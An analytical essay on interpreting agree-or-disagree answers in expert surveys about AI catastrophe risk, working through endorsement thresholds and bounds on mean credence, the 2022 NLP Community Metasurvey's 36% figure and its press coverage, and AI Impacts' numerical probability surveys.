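# Interpreting disagreement in expert surveys about AI risk

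## What an agree-or-disagree answer says about probability

In some expert surveys about AI risk, people who study or build AI give a number, such as the chance of human extinction. In many others, they mark whether they agree with a statement. Newspapers and advocates then quote the share who agreed, and often count everybody else as thinking a catastrophe improbable. Whether that count is fair depends on how people turn a probability into a yes or a no. Economists have studied this since at least the 1960s, and philosophers have also written about it at length, mostly using examples such as buying a car, having a baby or holding a lottery ticket.

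A typical case is a 2022 survey of researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. Of those who took a side, 36% agreed that a catastrophe from AI decisions was plausible this century, as Michael, Holtzman and colleagues reported in *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2023). It is natural to wonder what the other 64% think. An invented item of the same family makes the problem easier to see:

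> It is plausible that AI will cause a disaster that kills more than a billion people before 2100.

Suppose that 40% of respondents agree and 60% do not. One researcher among the 60% puts the chance of such a disaster at 8%. She disagrees because she would call something "plausible" only if she half expected it. But an 8% chance of a billion deaths is 80 million deaths in expectation, and she may well be very worried about it. A headline that lists her among the experts who find AI catastrophe improbable is correct in the sense that she thinks it probably won't happen, but most readers will take it to mean that she isn't worried.

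Her 8% is her credence, the probability she gives to the claim. Her endorsement threshold is the lowest credence at which she would agree with the statement, and it is above 8%. A respondent endorses a statement by agreeing with it and declines to endorse it by giving any other answer, including opt-out answers that take no side, such as "insufficiently informed" or "question is ill-posed".

### Three states that people call uncertainty

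Describing the people who decline as "uncertain" groups together several largely unrelated states of mind.

Someone who gives the billion-death disaster a middling probability, say 40%, is uncertain whether it will happen, as they would be about a coin toss, but may still be quite sure that 40% is the right figure.

Low confidence in one's own credence is different from a low credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Formal Representations of Belief* retells an example by the philosopher Julia Staffel, in which a person will draw two million marbles from a jar of red and black marbles in unknown proportion. After twenty draws, nineteen of them black, the person's credence that the last marble will be black is 0.95. After a million draws, 900,000 of them black, it is 0.90. The first credence is higher but less stable. Five red marbles in a row would lower the observed share of black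 from 95% to 76% after twenty draws, but would barely change it after a million. Credences about AI catastrophe are presumably more like the credence after twenty draws.

Some philosophers think a single number misdescribes a state like this, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* introduces the models they use instead. In such a model, a researcher's credence might be "anywhere from 2% to 30%". In *Measuring Expectations* (2004), the economist Charles Manski suggested that survey designers let people report such a range. If the researcher's threshold is 10%, which is inside the range, we can't tell from the range alone whether she will agree.

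Some people have no view at all, which the philosopher Jane Friedman distinguishes from being neutral. In *Suspended Judgment*, Friedman (2013) notes that before opening her paper, most of her readers had not suspended judgement about whether Charles de Gaulle took a walk along the Seine on 24 July 1967, because they had never considered the question. A reader who starts to think about it but is interrupted and drops it has still not suspended judgement. For Friedman, suspending judgement means taking an attitude of settled indecision, which a person can do while leaning to one side. An AI researcher who has read the arguments and concluded that nobody can tell has suspended judgement. But a researcher who has spent a career on speech recognition and first meets the billion-death disaster in the questionnaire has no view yet, and any number they give is likely to be made up on the spot.

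Philosophers disagree about whether suspended judgement is just a credence. On one view, it is any credence strictly between 0 and 1, which would mean that nearly every AI researcher suspends judgement. Friedman argues against this view using cases in which she thinks a person must have a credence of 0 but may still suspend judgement. A reply, *Absence of evidence against belief as credence 1* (2022), contends that her argument conflates two notions of rationality and two kinds of missing evidence. Survey analysts don't need to settle that dispute, but they do need to know that a respondent who would say 40%, one who would tentatively say 8% and one who has never thought about the question can all tick the same box.

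Adding an "uncertain" option helps less than one might hope. *The Use of Intentions Data to Predict Behavior* (Manski 1989) examines a US census question that asked women whether they expected to have any more children, with the answers yes, no and uncertain. If all the women used the same two probability cutoffs to choose an answer, and the analyst knew them, "uncertain" would mean that a woman's probability of having another child lay between the two. Manski concludes that the answers are difficult to interpret if the cutoffs vary between women in ways the analyst does not understand.

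### The threshold model

The idea that a yes answer reflects a probability cutoff comes from research on shopping. Interviewers used to ask American households whether they planned to buy a car in the next six or twelve months, and the answers predicted purchases rather poorly. The economist F. Thomas Juster proposed that a household answers yes when its probability of buying is high enough, given the wording, for a yes to be more accurate than a no. Those who do not say yes include people whose probability is too low and people who are too unsure to report a plan, and many of them have a probability well above zero. In *What Does an Intentions Survey Measure?*, Juster (1966) used his own summer holiday to show how much the answer depends on the wording. He would say yes if asked whether he "expected" to go and no if asked whether he "planned" to, and he didn't know whether he "intended"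 to. He put his chances of going at about nine in ten.

Carried over to the invented item, the model has one line. Write *c* for the respondent's credence in the disaster, as they understand the statement, and *t* for their endorsement threshold:

agree if *c* ≥ *t*; decline if *c* < *t*.

In this model, a person who declines to agree shows only that their credence is below the threshold *t*. The word "plausible" helps set *t*, so replacing it with "likely" raises *t* without changing the person's credence in the disaster.

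Estimating *t* resembles the philosophical problem of how probable a claim must seem before a person believes it. According to the Lockean thesis, belief is credence at or above some threshold between one half and certainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes versions in which the threshold is the same for everybody, is lower for bold people than for timid ones, or depends on context. Juster thought that cutoffs probably vary between households, and AI researchers' cutoffs probably vary at least as much.

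Philosophers also disagree about how much confidence ordinary belief requires. Hawthorne, Rothschild and Spectre (2016), in *Belief is weak*, hold that people need only think something likely to believe it, but need something closer to complete confidence to assert it. A later response, *Strong belief is ordinary*, accepts that this weak notion of belief is interesting and important but argues that common sense also has a strong one. Either way, one respondent may tick "agree" to mean "I suppose so", while another may tick it only for claims they would assert publicly. The word "plausible" adds further variation. Michael and colleagues concede that people could have read it in their survey as "possible" or as "likely", and experiments on probability words find that people differ widely in how they interpret them.

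One weakness of the model is that people may consider more than their credence when deciding whether to agree. In Lara Buchak's example, a bus has hit a parked car at night. In one version, the only evidence is that the blue company runs 90% of the buses in the area. In the other, the companies are equally large and a witness who is right 90% of the time says the bus was blue. The credence that the bus was blue is 0.9 in both, yet many people would believe the witness but hesitate to convict a company based on its market share. Similarly, an AI researcher might find an abstract argument for catastrophe fairly convincing and assign it a high probability, but still not "agree" without more concrete evidence. Letting *t* depend on the kind of evidence would address this, but it adds another unknown.

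### What the share who agree reveals about the average

Suppose, generously, that everyone has the same threshold *t* and that a share *A* agrees. Each person who agrees has a credence somewhere between *t* and 1, and each person who declines has one between 0 and *t*. The mean credence is lowest if everyone who agrees sits exactly at *t* and everyone who declines sits at 0. That gives *A*·*t*. It is highest if those who agree are certain and those who decline are only just short of *t*, which gives *A* + (1 − *A*)·*t*. Hence

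*A*·*t* ≤ mean credence ≤ *A* + (1 − *A*)·*t*.

With 40% agreeing, the bounds come out as follows.

| Shared threshold | Lowest possible mean | Highest possible mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 40.6% |
| 10% | 4% | 46% |
| 50% | 20% | 70% |
| 90% | 36% | 94% |

These bounds are wide. At a threshold of 10%, the same 40% agreement could come from a profession that almost unanimously dismisses the disaster or from one that, on average, gives it close to even odds. The extremes are unrealistic, since no real group consists only of people at 0% and people at exactly 10%, but the answers don't rule out most of the values in between. Analysts also rarely know *t*. If they know only that people's thresholds lie somewhere between 10% and 50%, the mean probability can be anything from 4% to 70%.

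Manski derived the bounds for a threshold of one half, where the floor and ceiling are 50 percentage points apart whatever share agrees. In his simplest example, everybody has a probability of 0.51 and answers yes. If everybody's probability falls to 0.49, nobody answers yes, so a change of two percentage points in what people think moves the share answering yes from 100% to zero.

A "disagree" answer does not show how far below the threshold the respondent's probability lies. In *The Logic of a Probability Survey*, Juster (1966) complains that surveys of buying intentions contain no information on how probabilities vary among the people who said no. This mattered because those households accounted for most of the purchases. He also thought the format made respondents work harder than necessary, since they have to judge both their own probability and the cutoff that the question implies,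 when the analyst only wants the probability. He argued that anybody who can compare the two should be able to report the probability directly.

Manski's data show that people who answer no can still have a substantial chance of doing what they were asked about. In autumn 1973, a US study asked former high-school students what they expected to be doing in October 1974. Of the 2,546 men who said they did not expect to be working, 42% were working a year later. In a separate fertility survey, 12% of the women who said they intended to have no more children went on to have a child, compared with 66% of those who said they intended to have more. These rates are compatible with sensible respondents who answered yes when they thought the probability was above one half and no when they thought it was below.

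Other answers do not fit a threshold of one half. About 17% of the men expected to be taking vocational or technical courses. With that threshold, between 9% and 59% of all the men should have taken them, but only 5% did. Even among those who had said yes, only 16% did. Manski declined to guess why. Either overconfidence or a threshold far below one half would explain the result. Researchers can check students' predictions by counting what they did a year later. They can't do this for a disaster that kills a billion people, so thresholds in AI surveys have to be measured some other way or left unknown.

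### Why disagreement is still evidence

None of this makes disagreement worthless. Suppose that half the respondents have a credence of 2% in the disaster and half have 20%, so that the average is 11%. Thresholds of 1%, 10% and 50% are equally common in both groups. People at 2% agree only if their threshold is 1%, so two thirds of them disagree. People at 20% agree if their threshold is 1% or 10%, so one third of them disagree. Among everyone who disagreed, then, the people at 2% outnumber the people at 20% by two to one, and the expected credence of a person who disagreed is

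(2/3 × 2%) + (1/3 × 20%) = 8%.

Learning that somebody disagreed should lower one's estimate of their credence in the disaster from 11% to 8%, and learning that they agreed should raise it to 14%. Both changes are in the expected direction but small, and a third of the people who disagreed still give the disaster a 20% chance.

How much a "disagree" answer should shift our estimate of a respondent's credence depends on what we know about thresholds, meaning how high a credence each respondent needs before agreeing. If everyone's threshold were 10%, only the people at 2% would disagree. If it were 50%, everyone would disagree and we would learn nothing from the answer. The calculation also assumes that thresholds are unrelated to credences. If everyone at 20% had a threshold of 50% and everyone at 2% had a threshold of 1%, only the more worried group would disagree. That pattern seems odd,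 and without evidence for it, disagreement is more likely to indicate a lower credence.

The case for reading disagreement as a belief that a disaster is improbable is strongest when the statement is weak. Almost any credence above zero is enough to agree that "It is possible that AI will cause a disaster that kills more than a billion people before 2100." A person who rejects this statement must think the chance is close to zero, unless they mean something unusual by "possible", so it is fair to report that they consider the disaster improbable. If "likely" replaces "possible", the threshold for agreement is presumably somewhere above one half, and a person who disagrees might hold a credence of 1% or 45%. Agreeing that the disaster is likely, however, reveals much more about a person's credence than agreeing that it is possible.

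"Plausible" falls in between. The meaning of "improbable" determines whether "they think it improbable" is a fair report of the people who declined to call an outcome plausible. If it means less likely than not, the report is accurate for every respondent whose threshold for "plausible" is 50% or lower, which may well be most of them. If it means a chance small enough to ignore, say under 1%, the report is accurate only for respondents whose threshold is 1% or lower, which would make "plausible" nearly synonymous with "possible". Writers very easily slip from the first meaning to the second.

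Readers can also go wrong by assuming that someone who rejects every individual route to an AI disaster must think a disaster unlikely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a similar pattern in the lottery paradox, in which a person believes of each ticket that it will lose but also believes that some ticket will win. Suppose a survey lists ten routes to disaster, no two of which can both happen, and a respondent gives each a 6% chance. If the respondent agrees only with statements they consider more than 50% likely, they would reject all ten but agree that a disaster will come by one of them, since the total is 60%.

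### Other reasons to decline

So far we have assumed that a person who declines has compared their credence with a threshold. People also decline for other reasons. Most of the reasons below appear in some form in the paper by Michael and colleagues, who collected comments from their respondents and carefully considered what the answers might mean.

- The statement sets the severity too high. Some respondents to the NLP survey objected that its benchmark, all-out nuclear war, was far too strong and said they would have agreed with something milder. A person who expects AI to kill ten million people will likewise reject the invented item. That is sound evidence about their credence in a billion deaths and says very little about their view of AI risk in general.
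- The respondent rejects a premise. Someone may think that "AI" is too loose a term to figure in a forecast, or that a statement about "artificial general intelligence" has no clear meaning. If there is a box for "question is ill-posed" they can tick it. If there isn't, they can disagree or skip the item.
- The respondent objects to the causal wording. Several people told Michael and colleagues that AI systems do not make decisions, because every such "decision" goes back to human choices about data, design and deployment. A person with this view could give a 30% chance to a war in which automated weapons kill a billion people, blame the generals, and disagree that AI will have caused it.
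- The respondent doesn't know enough, and either says so or, lacking a box for it, picks the answer that feels less committal. For many people that will be "disagree", since agreeing with a prediction of a billion deaths feels like sticking one's neck out.
- The answer is a signal. Michael and colleagues suggest reading their results as "something between objective beliefs and signaling behavior". A statement about catastrophe calls to mind a known camp, and a respondent may disagree mainly to keep a distance from it. They add that the people who would attack an opinion need not be the same people who would defend its opposite, so an analyst cannot assume that a reversed statement would produce the mirror image of the result.

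Apart from the complaint about severity, each of these reasons is compatible with any credence, so the bounds on the mean are looser. In the invented item, 40% agree and everyone shares a threshold of 10%. If 10% of the sample decline to agree for reasons unrelated to their credence, whether by opting out or by ticking "disagree", only the remaining 50% have shown that they are below the threshold. The highest possible mean then rises from 46% to 40% + (50% × 10%) + 10%, or 55%. Signalling can also loosen the lower bound, because a respondent who agrees out of solidarity with worried colleagues may have a credence below their own threshold. If enough people do this, the true mean could be below the floor of 4%.

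## The 2022 NLP Community Metasurvey

The 36% figure comes from the NLP Community Metasurvey, which Julian Michael and ten colleagues, most of them at New York University, ran in May and June 2022, about five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They took the idea from a survey of philosophers. Respondents marked whether they agreed with each of 32 statements, such as that most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value. They also guessed what share of their colleagues would agree, hence the "meta" in the name. Michael and colleagues mainly wanted to find out where NLP researchers were wrong about each other's opinions. They picked statements that people in the field were already arguing about in public, including the one about catastrophe.

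The survey took about 20 minutes. With 32 statements, 32 guesses and a page of personal questions, that left less than 20 seconds for each answer. Michael and colleagues suspect that some respondents answered an easier question in place of a hard one, such as "will AI make things very weird and different pretty soon?"

### Who answered

Michael and colleagues report results for 327 of the 480 people who finished the survey. These 327 had each co-authored at least two papers in the previous three years at the main venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's professional body. The team counted 6,323 authors who met that condition, so about 5% of them answered. If the 327 were a random sample, the margin of error on the 36% would be about five percentage points either way.

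The respondents weren't a random sample. The team emailed the ACL's members, wrote personally to 568 prolific authors, handed out stickers at a conference in Dublin and promised to donate $10 to charity for each respondent. More respondents heard about the survey on Twitter (37%) than through any other channel, including the ACL email (21%), and about three quarters used Twitter to follow or discuss NLP. Respondents were more likely than ACL members to live in the United States (58% against 35%) and less likely to live in Asia and the Pacific (8% against 26%). Nearly three quarters of respondents worked in academia.

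It is hard to say whether this pushed the 36% up or down. Michael and colleagues decided against reweighting the answers to match the ACL's membership, partly because only about 26 of the 327 respondents (8%) were Asian researchers, and they may differ from the Asian researchers who didn't respond.

### What the statement asks

Respondents judged whether it was "plausible" that, at some point this century, "decisions made by AI or machine learning systems could cause" a catastrophe "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war". Nearly every part of that statement is ambiguous.

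The statement has two hedges, "plausible" and "could". "Plausible" can mean anything from possible to likely, and "could" extends that range to lower probabilities. Someone who reads the statement literally might agree that AI *could* cause a catastrophe, in the sense that a nuclear power station could melt down, while putting the chance of it happening at one in a thousand. Other people will ignore the "could" and ask themselves whether a catastrophe is a serious prospect.

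The same two words appear in the neighbouring statement, that labour automation "could plausibly lead to" changes on the scale of the Industrial Revolution, and 73% agreed with it. So at least about 37% of respondents agreed that an economic upheaval was plausible but did not agree that a catastrophe was. If each of them required the same probability before calling either outcome plausible, they must have thought the catastrophe less likely than the upheaval, wherever they set that threshold. This is some of the firmer evidence in the survey about people who declined to endorse the catastrophe statement, though people may well require a different probability before calling something terrible "plausible".

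The statement refers to "decisions made by AI", which is narrower than "AI". If a terrorist uses a chatbot to help design a pathogen, the decision to release it is the terrorist's, so a researcher who mostly fears that kind of misuse has a good reason to disagree with the statement. Futurism, a technology news site, pointed out this restriction when it covered the result. However, the statement doesn't require artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, and even a simple classifier would count if enough depended on it.

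When asked about a catastrophe "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war", one respondent may imagine a war that kills several hundred million people and another a war that ends civilisation, which is a much higher threshold. Michael and colleagues add that such an extreme reference point may be too far from what researchers normally think about for them to give a well-calibrated answer. People can also take the phrase to describe either the scale of the disaster or its type. The French-language Canadian site Pieuvre noticed this ambiguity and suggested that researchers might have had military uses of AI in mind.

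In the comments, some respondents called the idea of AI causing a nuclear war ridiculous, because nobody would ever hand it the "big red button". Others thought that an AI supplying one minor indicator could plausibly set off a catastrophe by making a mistake when tensions between countries were already high. Two people could therefore agree completely about AI and geopolitics and still give opposite answers, because they imagined AI in different roles.

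The comments also contained the two complaints described earlier, that nuclear war was too strong a comparison and that AI systems don't make decisions.

### Four answers and three ways out

Respondents could tick "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" or "disagree". Michael and colleagues left out a midpoint because they wanted people to consider which side they were on. They instructed respondents to use the "weakly" answers even for views that only just fell on one side, for example "depends, leaning negative".

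A researcher who was torn over whether a catastrophe is plausible, but leaned slightly towards no, was therefore supposed to choose "weakly disagree". The published 36% combines both levels of agreement, and the remaining 64% combines both levels of disagreement, so this researcher is counted with a colleague who finds the whole idea absurd. Michael and colleagues warn that their totals probably include many people who don't strongly hold the view they are counted under.

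The paper shows the split between full and weak answers to the catastrophe statement as coloured bars, without percentages. It does give figures for another statement, which predicted an "NLP winter", a collapse in funding and jobs, within ten years. In total, 30% agreed, but only 7% chose "agree" rather than "weakly agree". If agreement about catastrophe were divided in the same proportion, the 36% would consist of about 8% who agreed and 28% who weakly agreed. There is no particular reason to expect the same proportion, but the example gives an idea of how much a total that combines full and weak agreement can hide.

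People who could not place themselves on either side had three opt-out answers:

- "Insufficiently informed on the issue" was for people who did not understand the statement or its subject well enough to form an opinion.
- "Question is ill-posed" was for people who rejected the choice between agreeing and disagreeing, or who thought the statement had no coherent meaning.
- "Prefer not to say" was for people who felt uncomfortable with all the other answers.

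None of these options really fits someone who understands the statement, has thought about it, and has concluded that nobody can tell whether it is true. Friedman calls this state of settled indecision suspended judgement. Some respondents in that state may have ticked "insufficiently informed" anyway, and the rest had to agree or disagree.

Michael and colleagues excluded opt-outs from the percentages, so the 36% who agreed with the catastrophe statement are a share of those who took a side. They report that opt-outs stayed below 20% on every statement and below 10% on three quarters of them. If 20% had opted out of the catastrophe statement, 29% of all respondents would have agreed and 51% would have disagreed, rather than 36% and 64%. If 10% had opted out, 32% would have agreed.

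When calculating correlations between statements, the team instead placed the same answers in the middle of the scale, between "weakly disagree" and "weakly agree". This counts a respondent who thinks a statement is meaningless as neutral about it. There may be no good way to put "ill-posed" on a scale from disagree to agree.

### Who agreed, and what else they believed

On average, respondents guessed that 37% would agree, almost exactly the true figure. This match is weak evidence that NLP researchers knew how divided they were on catastrophe, because respondents seem to have guessed something in the high thirties whenever they expected a view to be in the minority. The average guess was never below 35% for any of the 32 statements, even one that only 17% of respondents agreed with. For nine statements it was between 35% and 38%, while actual agreement on those nine ranged from 30% to 51%.

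Women agreed more often (46%), as did people who considered themselves part of an underrepresented minority in NLP (53%). Women made up about a quarter of the sample and underrepresented minorities slightly more, which implies that roughly 33% of respondents who were not women agreed, as did roughly 30% of those outside the minority group.

Michael and colleagues suggest that these groups are more pessimistic about our ability to manage dangerous technology because it has already harmed them disproportionately. That may be right, but the groups could also have had a lower threshold for "plausible" or pictured a different kind of catastrophe. Acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with statements regardless of content, seems a poor explanation for women's answers. Women agreed more often than men that the carbon footprint of large models should be a major concern (78% against 51%), but much less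 often that a model trained only on text could understand language (37% against 58%).

Michael and colleagues also looked for groups of answers that tend to vary together, and their results only partly support the idea that the 36% are people who expect superhuman AI. Agreement about catastrophe was one of the strongest elements in a cluster they call "Deep Learning Pessimism", along with the views that most NLP research is dubious, that work on explaining and interpreting models is on the wrong track, and that the field's future impact will not be good. The statements about AGI were at the top of a separate cluster, "Concern about Fast Progress", and catastrophe was not among that cluster's five strongest elements.

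The pessimism cluster accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the answers, and people who agreed with the statement about catastrophe also tended to agree with the statements about AGI. Still, some of the 36% who agreed about catastrophe were probably critics who think the technology works badly. Such critics have good reason to worry about a government connecting one of today's models to its early-warning system.

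Most respondents who agreed that a catastrophe was plausible were still optimistic about their own field. Of all respondents, 87% expected NLP research to have a positive impact on the world in the future, and 23% both expected this and considered a catastrophe plausible. A catastrophe seemed plausible to 32% of those who expected a positive impact and 60% of those who did not.

These numbers are not quite consistent, since 32% of 87% is 28%, not 23%. The 23% is probably a share of all respondents, including those who opted out of either statement. If so, about 17% of respondents opted out of at least one of the two. At most that share would have opted out of the catastrophe statement, so those who agreed with it would make up at least about 30% of the whole sample.

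### What the 36% says about probability

The table applies the earlier bounds on average credence to the catastrophe statement, again assuming that everyone shares one endorsement threshold. The last two columns give the bounds if 20% of respondents opted out and could have had any credence.

| Shared threshold | Lowest mean, no opt-outs | Highest mean, no opt-outs | Lowest mean, 20% opt-outs | Highest mean, 20% opt-outs |
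|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 36.6% | 0.3% | 49.3% |
| 10% | 3.6% | 42.4% | 2.9% | 53.9% |
| 50% | 18% | 68% | 14.4% | 74.4% |

At a threshold of 10%, the average probability that NLP researchers in the sample gave to a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war could have been as low as 4% or as high as 42%. Even 4% is alarming for an event of that size, and 42% would make it nearly as likely as not this century. The 10% threshold is also a guess at what respondents meant by "plausible".

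The weak answers could considerably narrow the range of possible mean credences. If respondents followed the instructions, a "weakly" answer means that their credence was close to their threshold. Suppose that half of the agreement and half of the disagreement was weak, that nobody opted out, and that everyone's threshold was 10%. Everyone who gave a weak answer then has a credence of about 10%, so the mean must lie between about 6.8% and 26.2%, rather than between 3.6% and 42.4%. Respondents may also have used "weakly" to mean that they had not thought much about the question, in which case the narrowing isn't justified. Analysts can only try this if they keep the four answers separate instead of merging them into two.

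### Testing the authors' interpretations

Michael and colleagues offer three interpretations of their own, and they hold up to different degrees.

In the survey, 36% of respondents agreed that AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* suggests that this underestimates how many researchers are seriously concerned about AI's negative impacts, since some who didn't agree said they would have agreed to a milder statement. Part of this argument is sound. Any catastrophe at least as bad as a nuclear war is also at least as bad as a disaster that kills ten million people, so a consistent respondent can't give the milder outcome a lower probability. Agreement with a milder version should therefore be at least 36%, and the comments suggest it would be higher.

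However, people can agree that a catastrophe is plausible without being seriously concerned about it. Some of the 36% may have agreed only because they took "plausible" to mean "possible", or may have chosen "weakly agree" when they were undecided. Counting these people would overstate serious concern, and nobody knows how many of them there are. Michael and colleagues also don't say how many respondents asked for milder wording. If "negative impacts" covers everything from pollution to misuse, they are certainly right that 36% is an underestimate, because 60% of the same respondents wanted the carbon footprint of large models to be a major concern. For catastrophic risk alone, the share who are seriously concerned could be above or below 36%.

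Their second interpretation is that for many respondents "plausible" did not mean "likely". Their evidence is the 23% who found a catastrophe plausible but expected NLP to do good. Someone who thought AI would probably cause the equivalent of a nuclear war would have trouble also expecting NLP research to do good, but someone who put the chance at 10% could call the catastrophe plausible and still expect good from NLP. The overlap is therefore decent evidence that a good part of the 36% counted probabilities below one half as plausible, which matters when deciding which row of the table to believe.

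A researcher could agree with both statements without contradiction. Michael and colleagues mention that the benefits might be large enough to outweigh even a serious risk of catastrophe. The statements also have different subjects, since one is about NLP research and the other is about any AI or machine learning system. A researcher could therefore think that translation software is good for the world and that autonomous weapons will destroy it. I suspect few respondents had either explanation in mind while answering in under 20 seconds, but the data can't rule them out.

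The third interpretation is that the answers are partly signals. Michael and colleagues argue that this does little harm to their main purpose, which is to compare the answers with the guesses, because signalling should affect both in the same way. That is a fair defence of the comparison, but it doesn't show that the widely quoted 36% figure reflects what respondents believe.

The results don't show whether respondents were signalling or stating what they believed. The "Deep Learning Pessimism" cluster would be expected whether disaffected researchers agreed with any statement critical of AI or sincerely believed all of the ones they endorsed. Michael and colleagues considered showing randomly chosen respondents a negated version of each statement, which would have helped, but decided that it would complicate the analysis too much.

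### How the press reported it

The first coverage followed the preprint in 2022. Felton (2022), in *A Third Of AI Researchers Think AI Could Cause "Catastrophic" Outcomes*, quoted the word "plausible" and reported the complaint that nuclear war was too strong a comparison. But the article presented the result as a view about AGI, which the statement does not mention, and referred to "humanity's destruction", which most people would consider much worse than a nuclear war.

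A second, larger wave of attention came in April 2023, after Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) included the survey in its yearly overview of the field, the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023). The report described it as "a survey widely distributed to NLP researchers", but several journalists credited it to Stanford. Bove (2023), in *A.I. could lead to a 'nuclear-level catastrophe'*, wrote of "researchers surveyed by Stanford", and a later article in Fortune (2023) called it a Stanford survey published in April. Readers who had spent the winter trying out ChatGPT would naturally have taken the answers as a reaction to it, but respondents had given them in spring 2022. Newer surveys have asked for probabilities directly. According to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026), experts in one 2026 survey put the chance at about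 20% that, within five years, AI would acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do harm on a scale that could kill millions.

The phrase "nuclear-level catastrophe", which was common in 2023 headlines, was not in the questionnaire. It comes from a short heading that Michael and colleagues gave the statement in their paper, and they note that respondents saw only the full statements.

Journalists also misdescribed what the respondents had done. Bove's article described ticking "agree" or "weakly agree" as "warning", and *Researchers predict artificial intelligence could lead to a 'nuclear-level catastrophe'* (Koberg, 2023) described it as predicting. The trade site IT-Online, using material from the company Atlas VPN, went furthest and reported that more than a third of experts believe AI "will cause" such a catastrophe this century. On that reading, the 36% would have to assign it a probability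 well above one half, and the overlap with optimism about NLP would make no sense.

A smaller error did more to misrepresent the respondents who did not agree with the statement. Koberg and IT-Online both quote it as beginning "It is possible", but respondents had read "It is plausible". Both also have the misprint "a least as bad", so they probably copied it from the same place. Koberg correctly adds that more researchers disagreed than agreed, but with the wrong word in the quotation, readers will take this to mean that most NLP researchers deny that an AI catastrophe is even possible. A respondent who put the chance at 8%, and thought that too low to call "plausible", would have agreed with the statement as Fox News printed it.

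## The AI Impacts surveys and their numerical answers

AI Impacts, a research organisation, has asked AI researchers for numerical probabilities since 2016. A respondent who writes "8%" has stated her credence, so readers don't need to guess her endorsement threshold. They can apply any threshold to the answers and see how the same people would have responded to an agree/disagree question.

### Three published surveys and one unpublished

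Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led all the surveys. The first, in 2016, went to researchers who had published the year before at the two main machine learning conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports 352 responses. The second ran from June to August 2022, starting as the NLP survey was ending, and 738 authors from the same two conferences took part. The third, in October 2023, invited authors from six conferences and journals, and 2,778 responded, about 15% of those contacted. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* presents the results of the third survey. It appeared as a preprint (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) and then, in revised form, in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, October 2025).

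AI Impacts kept most questions the same across its surveys. It also randomly assigned respondents different wordings of some questions, which makes parts of each survey a split-ballot experiment.

A fourth survey ran in 2024. In AI Impacts' October 2025 *FAQ*, Grace promised its results "soon", but AI Impacts does not seem to have published them yet. The latest available results in the series are therefore from October 2023, and researchers' opinions may well have changed since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) covered a newer survey in which more than half of the researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, AI Impacts asked respondents what rate of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and 35% chose a slower one. The two questions are too different to show a trend.

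### Dividing 100% among five outcomes

Nearly every respondent answered a question about "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents had to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, then divide 100% probability among five possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The figures below cover 2,704 people and come from AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

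| Effect of HLMI on humanity | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Extremely good, such as humanity quickly coming to flourish more | 23% | 10% |
| On balance good | 29% | 25% |
| Roughly neutral | 21% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 18% | 15% |
| Extremely bad, such as human extinction | 9% | 5% |

The mean probability for the worst outcome is almost twice the median because a minority of respondents gave it a high probability. About one in ten gave it at least 25%.

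In the survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. But 48% of these optimists, or about a third of the whole sample, also gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If AI Impacts had asked only whether people agreed that HLMI would be good for humanity, it could not have distinguished these respondents from the optimists who gave such an outcome a lower chance.

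Another question in the same survey shows that a group can look dismissive of AI risk when it isn't asked for probabilities. AI Impacts asked 671 respondents to what extent people's concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstanding AI research. Of these, 44% answered "to a large extent" and another 11% answered "almost entirely". Yet 58% of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If the 671 are typical of all respondents, at least one in eight held both views. They may have been thinking of the public's worries about robots with guns, or about discrimination and jobs, and had different reasons for their own estimates.

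### Turning the numbers into votes

Suppose that AI Impacts had instead asked these people to agree or disagree that HLMI "poses a serious risk of an extremely bad outcome", and that they all had the same endorsement threshold. The shares that Grace and colleagues report for 2023 are enough to work out the result.

| Shared threshold | Agree | Decline | Share of decliners who gave 5% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
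| 5% | 58% | 42% | none |
| 10% | 38% | 62% | about 32% |
| 25% | about 10% | about 90% | about 53% |

The same respondents, with the same beliefs, could split so that a majority, a large minority or a small fringe agree that the risk is serious, depending on what they take "serious" to mean. A newspaper could report the last result as "nine in ten AI researchers reject claims of serious risk", although more than half of the researchers in that 90% gave the outcome at least a 5% chance.

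The 62% of respondents who gave a probability below 10% are a mixed group. Roughly a third of them, or about 20% of the whole sample, gave a probability of at least 5%.

The other two thirds, who make up 42% of all respondents, gave less than 5%. This large group is easily overlooked when people quote the median. Some of them gave exactly zero, though at most 36% of all respondents can have done so, because 64% gave a probability above zero to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. A journalist who had seen only the vote and guessed that most of the people who declined put the risk below 5% would have been right, but could not have told from the vote alone whether the share was two thirds, all of them or hardly any.

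The numerical answers also show where the average falls within the earlier bounds. With 38% agreeing at a shared threshold of 10%, the mean credence had to be between 3.8% and 44%. It was 9%, much closer to the lower bound. On the three extinction questions discussed below, the mean was about a quarter of the way up from the lower bound. If the NLP researchers' credences were distributed similarly and their threshold for "plausible" was 10%, their 36% agreement would correspond to a mean of roughly 9% to 14%. That is a guess about a different group answering a different question, but it is better founded than picking a number from the full range of 3.6% to 42.4%.

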